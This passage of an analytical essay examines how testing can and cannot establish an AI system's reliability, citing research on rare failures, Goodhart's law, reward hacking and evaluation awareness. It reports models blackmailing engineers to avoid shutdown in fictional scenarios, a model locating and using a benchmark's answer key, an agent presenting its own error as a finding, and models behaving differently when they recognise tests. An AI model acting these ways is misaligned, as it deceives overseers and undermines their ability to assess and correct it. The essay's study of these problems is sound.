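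Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible. They denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could establish, although others often attributed one to them. But they thought that with enough computing power, the main doubt would shift to the testing equipment and to whatever decides which outputs are correct. This seems right for an AI, because its builder can generate a million questions about human anatomy overnight but would need someone to mark the answers.

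### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

Since 2025, researchers have tried to learn more from small tests of language models. They have mainly been concerned with harmful behaviour, because even rare failures happen often when a model receives so many messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that happens once in a million messages would happen more than 2,500 times a day.

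A model does not always answer the same query in the same way, so a query that fails to produce bad behaviour today may have a small chance of producing it tomorrow. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. It shows how close the model came to failing, whereas an ordinary pass or fail mark does not distinguish a safe query from one that happened to get a safe answer. When Angell and colleagues took one answer from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, but when they took 10,000 answers to each, 74% produced at least one.

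To make their forecast, Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as floods, suggests that these points will often lie close to a straight line. They extend the line to forecast the score of the worst query in 10,000 or 100,000, even if the test contained only 1,000.

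They tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, among other things. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader set of trials, they forecast how likely the single worst query was to elicit the behavior being tested. Of those forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. This is impressive for a prediction about events that are mostly absent from the test, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether an AI deserves 99% or 99.9% confidence.

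The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, and that the straight line continues. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what happens when these assumptions do not hold. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to fail. A test of a million prompts will probably include none, while ten billion prompts in real use will include about a hundred. If the model's scores on ordinary prompts contain little information about the rare ones, no forecast from those scores can be accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

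To address this, Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model so that its worst failures would lie closer to the line used to forecast them. In two artificial settings, a password game and a simple world with traps, this reduced the squared forecasting error by factors of 14 to 60. The idea is odd but reasonable, because a less predictable system is harder to rely on even if it fails no more often. It would not help the builder assess an AI that already exists, because retraining would produce a different AI.

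Other researchers make failures more common during the test and then correct their estimates to account for this. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers likelier. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Liu and colleagues don't alter the model. They spend more of their samples on partial answers that seem likely to end in failure, and reduce the weights of those samples to compensate. Their estimates are correct on average, but each applies to a single prompt.

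Kim and colleagues search instead for the kinds of question on which a model fails. In the best case, they needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for equally precise results, though the reduction was usually much smaller. The method learns from the failures it finds early, and if it finds none, it continues sampling at random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a similar weakness in methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for inputs that trigger a rare output often find none and return an estimate of zero. Another method avoids the zeros but tends to overestimate the probability.

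One could apply the same techniques to factual errors, by measuring how much probability an AI gives to wrong answers and looking for questions on which it nearly fails. This might reveal weak subjects that a count of right answers would miss. But an AI with a flaw in one subject may not come close to failing in any other. It could give almost no probability to wrong answers about shares and chemistry, but almost all of it to a wrong answer about tails. All of these methods also need a person or program that can recognise a failure, and no person or program can do that for tails.

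## Does reliability in some subjects carry over to others?

Nobody can grade the AI's answers about tails, so the builder has to judge its reliability on that subject from its record in others. Logic alone never justifies this inference. The American mathematician Edward Moore proved this for simple machines in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another, and the state determines the output. An experimenter can choose the inputs and record the outputs but cannot open the machine.

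Moore showed that no finite experiment can identify a machine about which the experimenter knows nothing else. For any experiment, some other machine would produce exactly the same outputs but behave differently in a longer one. Such a machine is easy to build. If the experiment consists of 3,000 questions, we can copy the original machine and add enough states to count to 3,000. The copy gives the original's answers to the first 3,000 questions, then switches to nonsense. We could also make the switch depend on the subject, so that the copy answers like a sound reasoner until a question mentions tails.

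The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar difficulty about rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine somebody who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers all fit addition, but they fit equally well an operation that Kripke called "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

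For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke used the example to ask whether anything about a person's past could make it true that they had meant addition all along. The builder's problem is more practical. The AI's program and weights determine how it would answer (apart from any random choices), but its answers so far don't reveal what it would say.

### When simplicity is a good reply

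The natural reply is that quus is a ridiculous rule and nobody should expect a machine to follow it. This is right about most machines, but the support for it cannot come from the record. If two rules both predict every answer we have seen, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them where they were:

$$\frac{P(\text{quus} \mid \text{record})}{P(\text{plus} \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{quus})}{P(\text{plus})}$$

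A long run of correct sums eliminates every rule that would have produced a mistake. Among the rules that remain, our confidence that the system is using addition rather than quus depends on how improbable we thought quus was before we saw any sums.

We have good reason to think a pocket calculator is very unlikely to have the exception at 57, because somebody would have had to add it on purpose. The calculator also uses the same circuits for large sums as for small ones, so testing it on small sums tests most of what it needs for large ones.

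Moore noted that experiments can reveal more about a machine if the experimenter knows that it belongs to a limited class, such as machines with no more than a certain number of states. But even a small machine can have behaviour that tests rarely trigger. A keypad lock that opens on one six-digit code needs only about seven states, yet someone pressing keys at random would need about a million presses, on average, to open it. Someone who took the cover off could find the code much sooner.

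The simplest rule for the machine may also not be the simplest rule for the examiner. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 binary digits, so the largest they can store is 2,147,483,647. In Java, adding 1 to that number gives −2,147,483,648. Preventing this absurd answer takes extra code, so the shortest program for adding two numbers computes something rather like quus.

The Java search bug that Ord and colleagues described is an example of this. The routine found the middle of a list by adding two positions together, and in a very long list the total came out negative. A tester who had tried a million lists of ordinary length and dismissed exceptions for long lists as too contrived to matter would have been wrong. Someone who read the code and knew how Java stores numbers could have predicted the failure.

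Nobody writes a trained network's routine for addition or any other task. Training might produce one method that works for all sums, or several partial methods that happen to agree on the training examples. Kim and colleagues tested a small model that made most of its errors when a fraction was 2/7, which shows that a quus-like exception can arise without anyone intending it. Only evidence about modern AIs can therefore settle whether their competence in one subject extends to another, and that evidence is mixed.

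### Evidence that ability is general

AI models that do well on one benchmark, a standard set of test questions, tend to do well on others. The research group Epoch AI relies on this to combine many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assigns each model one number for capability, *C*, and assigns each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*, for how sharply scores rise with capability. The model's expected score is then

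$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

If ability at mathematics had nothing to do with ability at programming, no single value of *C* could predict a model's scores in both.

A model's scores can differ a little between subjects. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 164. Astra scores 170 on mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Each of these subject scores is within four points of the same model's overall score, but the differences are enough to change which model is ahead.

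This is evidence for the builder, because it makes an AI that is brilliant at shares and hopeless at chemistry less likely. But it is weaker than it looks. Even if scores in two subjects have a correlation of 0.8, which is high, predicting one from the other still leaves a typical error 60% as large as we would have made without knowing the other score. Correlations also describe only differences between models. If every model were wrong about tails, they would all score zero on a benchmark about tails, and there would be no differences to correlate with scores in other subjects. Models trained on much the same human writing could easily share such a flaw.

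Correlation also doesn't explain why the scores rise together. A developer who spends more on training usually improves a model's mathematics and programming at once, even if the model uses separate methods for each. Researchers can get better evidence by training a model in one situation and looking for changes in another.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such experiments at Anthropic. They started from a case in which good behaviour had failed to carry over. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers attributed this largely to safety training that consisted mostly of chat conversations, which had been enough for models used for chat but not for a model acting on its own with software tools.

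Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15% after training on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the test. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this training text.

The researchers then trained a model on conversations much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This worked just as well with a twenty-eighth of the text. The model also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on near-copies of the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate was 19%.

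So the training data's resemblance to the test did not reliably predict what would carry over. The advice conversations looked different from the blackmail scenarios but called for the same ethical reasoning, which the model seems to have learned from them. The experiments concern conduct, and a model's ethics might carry over from one situation to another even if its factual accuracy does not. Still, the results make it hard to argue that trained networks only ever learn a separate habit for each situation.

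Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found more carry-over of this kind. They had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the researchers knew in advance which problems to look for, while the builder has no such list for the AI's thinking about tails.

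Anthropic's experience since then has been mixed. Lindsey wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had seen the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on near-copies of the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Developers mostly find out which training carries over by testing the model in other situations.

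### Evidence that ability is uneven

When a person passes an exam, we infer that they can do many things the exam did not cover. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) explains why this inference works for people and might fail for AI. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. A good exam has questions that catch each of them, so a person who answers every question correctly probably understands the concept. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, the same exam may miss them. The paper calls the resulting false appearance of understanding a "potemkin", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

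This is Moore's problem again, now with an explicit practical reply. A short exam can identify how a human thinks because the examiner already knows roughly which ways of thinking are possible for humans, but the examiner knows much less about which are possible for a neural network.

To look for potemkins, the researchers chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias. They asked seven models to define each concept, recognise examples of it, produce an example to order, and edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly. Where guessing would succeed half the time, they doubled the failure rate, so that 100% meant no better than chance. The rate was 55% for recognising examples and 40% for each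 of the other two tasks.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that did not rhyme. When asked about the word afterwards, it answered correctly that the word did not rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme and recognize that the word did not rhyme would hardly ever choose it.

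The models in this study, which also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Anthropic's newest model comes close to matching most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that the unevenness no longer consists of simple errors and has become harder to describe. This is only partly good news for an examiner, because a weakness that is hard to describe is also hard to write a test for.

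To look for such weaknesses, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used lists of requirements based on the standards Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

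One of the failures is especially relevant to a builder assessing an astonishing claim. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra could write and run the experiment's code perfectly well, but it did not recognize that its own error had caused the result.

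Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which had just set a record of 174 on the Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

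Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on the index, but on Epoch's tasks Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, so the index was a poor predictor of how the two would compare at this work. The study is small and reflects one organisation's taste, and Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. A model can also write a dull article without asserting anything false. But the gap between the two models is hard to explain by taste alone.

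In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think the pattern is general. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes an experiment from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

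The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human authors gave the agents' papers overall marks of two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents had also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. In dozens of rounds of review, these systems never accepted a draft, and they pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents added caveats and carried on as before. Like GPT-4o with its poem, they had a correct judgement of their work but could not use it to improve the work.

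This evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since surpassed, although a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways. The gap may well narrow, but it has a plausible cause. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program. They cannot so easily reward it for good judgement, and still less for correct answers in philosophy and ethics, where graders themselves disagree.

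### Which similarities justify the inference?

Let *e* again be the probability that the AI has a flaw that could make it wrong about tails, and let *s* be the probability that such a flaw, if the AI had one, would have shown up in tests of other subjects. If a sound AI always passes, Bayes' rule reduces *e* after a pass to

$$\frac{e(1-s)}{1-es} \approx e(1-s).$$

The earlier one-in-a-million claim had even odds when *e* was one in 10,000. To get *e* from 1% down to that level, the builder needs tests for which *s* is about 99%. Asking more questions in the same subjects increases *s* only up to a point.

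The best reason to think *s* is high is that the AI uses the same mechanism in both subjects. Small sums are a good test of a calculator because it adds small and large numbers the same way. In a trained network, the mechanism is hidden, and different mechanisms may produce similar behaviour. If a change made in one subject also appears in the other, as in the experiments with ethical advice, that is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a correlation between scores.

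Reliability in one subject is also better evidence of reliability in another if the AI learned both under similar correction. When training rewards a model for correct answers to many kinds of checkable mathematics problem, it can remove errors in all of them. Success on some kinds is then a fair guide to success on the rest, but a poor guide to success on work that nobody could mark during training.

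A model's success on one task is weaker evidence than one might expect that it will succeed on another task on the same topic, or on one that people find easier. A model can define a concept and fail to use it. A person who can run a complicated experiment will usually notice when the equipment is broken, but Astra did not.

The builder can also measure how well such inferences work by predicting the AI's reliability in one subject from its results in the others before testing it there. If the prediction holds in each of 19 subjects, the chance that it will hold in the next is 20/21, or about 95%, by the rule that Littlewood and Strigini used for development methods. This assumes that the next subject resembles the first 19, which is doubtful for tails.

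It makes more sense to split the claim about tails into steps and ask which of them the builder has tested. The AI has to interpret camera images, which the builder can test on hands and on dogs' tails. It needs some knowledge of anatomy, which any doctor can check. It also has to judge what people fail to see, and psychologists have supplied test cases for that. In one experiment, about half the viewers counting passes in a basketball video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. The builder could show the AI similar videos and ask it to predict what viewers would miss. Those predictions can be checked because the viewers see the gorilla when they watch again. The last step is to conclude that people have a blindness that persists even when they look again, and the builder has no test case for that.

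## What is a test worth once systems are selected or trained to pass it?

Developers usually try many versions of an AI, keep the ones that score well and train them further on whatever they got wrong, so the AI has already passed many tests by the time an examiner sees it. The statistics of testing ignore this process and treat the AI as finished before anyone measures it. Suppose that Yudkowsky's builder had made 1,000 versions of the AI, each wrong 5% of the time. By luck alone, about two of them would have made two errors or fewer in 200 questions. A builder who kept one of those would have an AI that matched the record in the story but erred five times as often as that record suggests.

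The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. He observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people start using it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a test can fail once systems are selected or trained to pass it, and these often occur together.

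Regressional Goodhart happens because every score is partly luck, so choosing the highest score also selects for good luck. The builder with 1,000 versions made this mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental of the four types because it affects every inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, the score is correlated with the quality over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. An examiner of AIs might notice that those with longer explanations are more often right, and then choose one that rambles because its explanations are the longest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that Bayes' rule can correct for regressional Goodhart, but extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because all the examiner's experience comes from the ordinary range.

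Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises a test score without improving the quality the test is meant to measure. A teacher who alters pupils' marks, for example, has not taught them anything. A developer who notices that good reasoners admit their doubts might train an AI to add "I may be wrong" to its answers. The AI would then resemble a good reasoner, but its reasoning would be unchanged.

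Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. A company selling an AI might find out which subjects the buyer tests and improve the AI only in those. The AI could also be the adversary, if it had something to gain from passing and could tell when it was being tested.

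### How much of a high score is luck?

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let an AI's score *S* be the sum of its quality *Q* and an error *X* that has nothing to do with its quality. Suppose that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero and the same variance. Now somebody tells us that the score is *s*. Since *Q* and *X* have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, we have no reason to credit one with more of it than the other. Their expected values must be equal, and they must add up to *s*, so

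$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid S=s] = \frac{s}{2}.$$

If quality (*Q*) and error (*X*) have equal variances, error accounts on average for half of a high score's distance above the mean. If the variances differ, the share due to quality is Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*X*)).

Suppose the builder tests 1,000 candidates and keeps the highest scorer. In units of the standard deviation of quality, *Q* and *X* each have a standard deviation of 1, and the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6, of which only 2.3 is quality.

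This is still a good result for the builder, because a candidate picked at random would have a quality of zero on average. But the best reasoner among the 1,000, with a quality of about 3.2, probably lost. A more accurate test would help. If the error had half the standard deviation of the quality, the winner would score about 3.6 and have a quality of about 2.9.

### Rare, large errors

Normally distributed errors are the mild case, because very large ones are very rare. Suppose instead that one candidate in a thousand has the answer key. It gets full marks whatever its quality and beats every candidate without the key. If the builder breaks ties at random and everything else stays the same, the winner's quality depends on the number of candidates as follows.

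| Candidates | Chance that at least one has the key | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

Testing more candidates finds a better AI, up to a point. Beyond that, the search mostly finds AIs that pass the test by cheating, and a builder who tests 10,000 candidates does no better than one who picks a candidate at random.

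AIs sometimes find a test's answer key. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was taking a test of web research when it noticed that the questions looked like a benchmark's. With the research skill that the test was supposed to measure, it worked out which benchmark it was, found the answers and used them.

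Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose a score is the sum of a candidate's quality and an independent error. Suppose also that the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal curve, and that quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. Very high scores then usually come from huge errors, so as the builder keeps raising the threshold for acceptance, the average quality of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates. If the error's tail is light enough, as a normal error's is, the average quality instead keeps rising for as long as better candidates exist. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that for certain heavy-tailed errors, quality even falls as scores rise among the top scores.

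Kwa and colleagues examined scores from two of the automatic graders that developers use in training and found them consistent with light tails, the reassuring case, though they warn that future graders may differ. They also concede that their positive result requires the error to be independent of the quality, which seems not to hold in practice. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online post with the same mathematics, found independence implausible because a measure typically behaves differently in different domains. For an AI with a subject-specific flaw, for example, the error in its score is small for questions about shares and huge for questions about tails, and drawing more candidates doesn't average it out.

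### Training against a grader

Training puts far more pressure on a measure than choosing among finished candidates does, because each round starts from what scored well in the last. The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Measuring real human preferences at every stage would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised language models to score well on the smaller ones, and tracked how the large model's scores changed.

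It rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores went on rising. When the language model wrote many answers and the small reward model picked the best, the true score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would ordinarily write, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. Improvement peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models, and ones with more training data, gave better results. As they note, regressional luck with normal errors could not have caused the fall, because it only makes improvement slower than the reward model's score suggests. An extremal effect or heavier-tailed errors must also have contributed.

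*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same decline when training uses no separate reward model, and reports that collecting fresh human judgements slows it, but by less each time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that true quality may also rise throughout, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. The grader's errors matter when they favour things that training can exploit. A grader that gives every answer ten marks too many, for example, does no harm because it still puts the answers in the right order.

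That suggests examining the grader before training begins, and one experiment has tested this. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models trained against one over-generous grader ended with true scores of 0.64 and 0.67, compared with 0.87 in control runs. Across six runs with over-generous graders, an error rate measured before training accounted for 77% of the variation in the damage. Six runs is a small sample, but it is encouraging that the damage was predictable at all.

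The most worrying example for anyone who judges a reasoner by how well it seems to think involves legal questions. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on a measure of good legal reasoning. On 320 questions kept out of training, its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and much more legal language, but its accuracy dropped by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* mentions a similar result for explanations. An automatic change to a model's instructions raised the agreement between its stated reasons and the approved ones from 23% to 80%, but the model had copied the vocabulary and was no better at finding defects.

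### Inspectors who repair what they find

Looking inside the AI doesn't let Yudkowsky's builder avoid this problem, because passing inspection also becomes a target as soon as the builder acts on the results.

Suppose an AI has 100 flaws. Reviewers can see 90 of them, and the other 10 are of a kind that no reviewer knows how to look for. The reviewers' first report is a good guide because it lists 90% of the flaws. The builder repairs all 90, asks for another review and receives a clean report. The AI now has a tenth as many flaws, but none of those left can appear in the report, which would be just as clean if there were 50 invisible flaws, or none. A builder who still thinks that reviews catch 90% of flaws will cut the estimated chance of a flaw by a factor of ten after reading the clean report, even though the report gives no reason to cut it at all.

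The earlier report, which lists 90 flaws, is better evidence than the final one about the flaws reviewers missed. If experience shows that reviewers usually find nine flaws in ten, the 90 they found suggest about ten more. Anyone who reads only the final report can't make this estimate, because two AIs can have identical clean reports even though one needed 90 repairs and the other needed none.

Real flaws vary in how easily reviewers notice them, but repeated review has much the same effect. A flaw that reviewers notice half the time has less than a 1% chance of surviving seven reviews, while one that they never notice is certain to survive. Repairs may also introduce new flaws. If one repair in ten does so, and a tenth of the new flaws are invisible, the AI will have about 11 invisible flaws instead of 10 by the time the reviewers are satisfied.

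This can happen even if the builder is honest, the reviewers are competent and the AI has no intention of deceiving anyone. Birds eat the moths they can see, so the surviving moths are well camouflaged. Careful inspection likewise makes flaws rarer, but the ones that remain are odder. This supports the commenter in the 2009 thread who suspected that a flaw about tails was especially likely in an AI whose code the builder had "proven" sound.

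Training can do this without any reviewers. An instrument might read the AI's internal activity and sound an alarm whenever it detects something like the denial macro. If the builder trains the AI until the alarm stops, the training may have removed the macro or changed it into a form the instrument cannot detect. Both outcomes stop the alarm, so training rewards them equally.

### Can a model recognise a test?

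A model that can tell tests from ordinary use might behave well only in tests. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, whether or not it changes the model's behavior. They measure it in three main ways, which often give conflicting results.

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked 37 open models to rate how test-like a conversation was, using a mixture of conversations from tests and from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. Many of them were only recognising the format. On prompts where real requests could look like benchmark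 questions and test questions could look like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622 and some of the stronger models did no better than guessing.

Researchers can also count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be taking a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found no sign of this in at least 93.9% of the outputs of each of six open models. Rates for leading models have sometimes been higher. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model referred to testing so often that the results would have been unreliable.

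The third approach is to read the model's internal activity. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found signs that a model had recognised a test in about 26% of problems on a programming benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. Heidari and colleagues found an internal difference between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six of their models. In the two models whose training stages they could compare, the difference was present before any training as an assistant. But the difference hardly predicted which outputs would mention testing, with correlations no higher than 0.19.

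A model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests and the older Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned testing unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An inspector who read only the written reasoning would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams showed how this can happen in models trained to have a harmless coding habit that was more common in tests. They resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing, and the habit was still more common in tests, by 7 percentage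 points in one model and 65 in another.

### Does it change what models do?

Sometimes it does, by a lot. In joint work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, which Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they added reasoning about being in a test. Training against covert misbehaviour had also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have been better recognition of tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing less and misbehave more. (Interfering with a network may have other effects too, so this isn't conclusive.)

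Other studies find very little difference in behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied. Donnelly and colleagues cite another, in which adding or removing remarks about testing had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models. A model's answer may already be fixed before the remark appears, or the model may recognise the test and behave the same way.

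The direction of the effect is not consistent either. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% of them on average. When the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, compliance fell to 13.2%, as one might expect if models behave better when they are being tested. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* suggests one reason for this inconsistency. When Qwen3-32B described a request as a test of its abilities, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it described the request as a test of its limits.

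Most of this evidence is about conduct, but the builder wants to know about accuracy. *Value Leakage* (2026) comes closer, because it studies how a model's own values bias its answers. Most of the models showed little or no sign of suspecting a test, but telling them explicitly that they were being evaluated greatly reduced their bias. A builder who announced every test might therefore overestimate how impartial the AI would be the rest of the time. Still, some of the studies found small effects, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss a long record of correct answers just because the AI could have recognised the tests. An AI with a subject-specific flaw could also pass tests without recognising them, because it could approach every question the same way and go wrong only when the subject was tails.

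### A theorem about passing tests

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) turns this worry into a theorem. It assumes that the tester observes only a finite set of interactions, and that the model can let its behaviour depend on some signal that goes with testing, such as the format of the prompt. It also assumes that two of the models the tester has to consider behave identically throughout the test but differently somewhere else. Under these assumptions, the tester cannot determine from any test of this kind which of the two models they have.

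The proof is short. If both models respond to every test interaction with the same probabilities, then every possible set of results is equally likely under both, and no analysis of the results can tell the models apart. This result is close to Moore's theorem about machines, and it depends mostly on the third assumption. Santos-Grueiro adds that the test itself can supply the signal. In that case, running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, since each carries the same signal.

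He also gives a bound that is more useful to a tester. Let *I* be the amount of information that the model receives about whether it is in a test, on a scale where certainty is worth about 0.69. Then the probability of any kind of behaviour can differ between tests and real use by at most

$$\sqrt{2I}.$$

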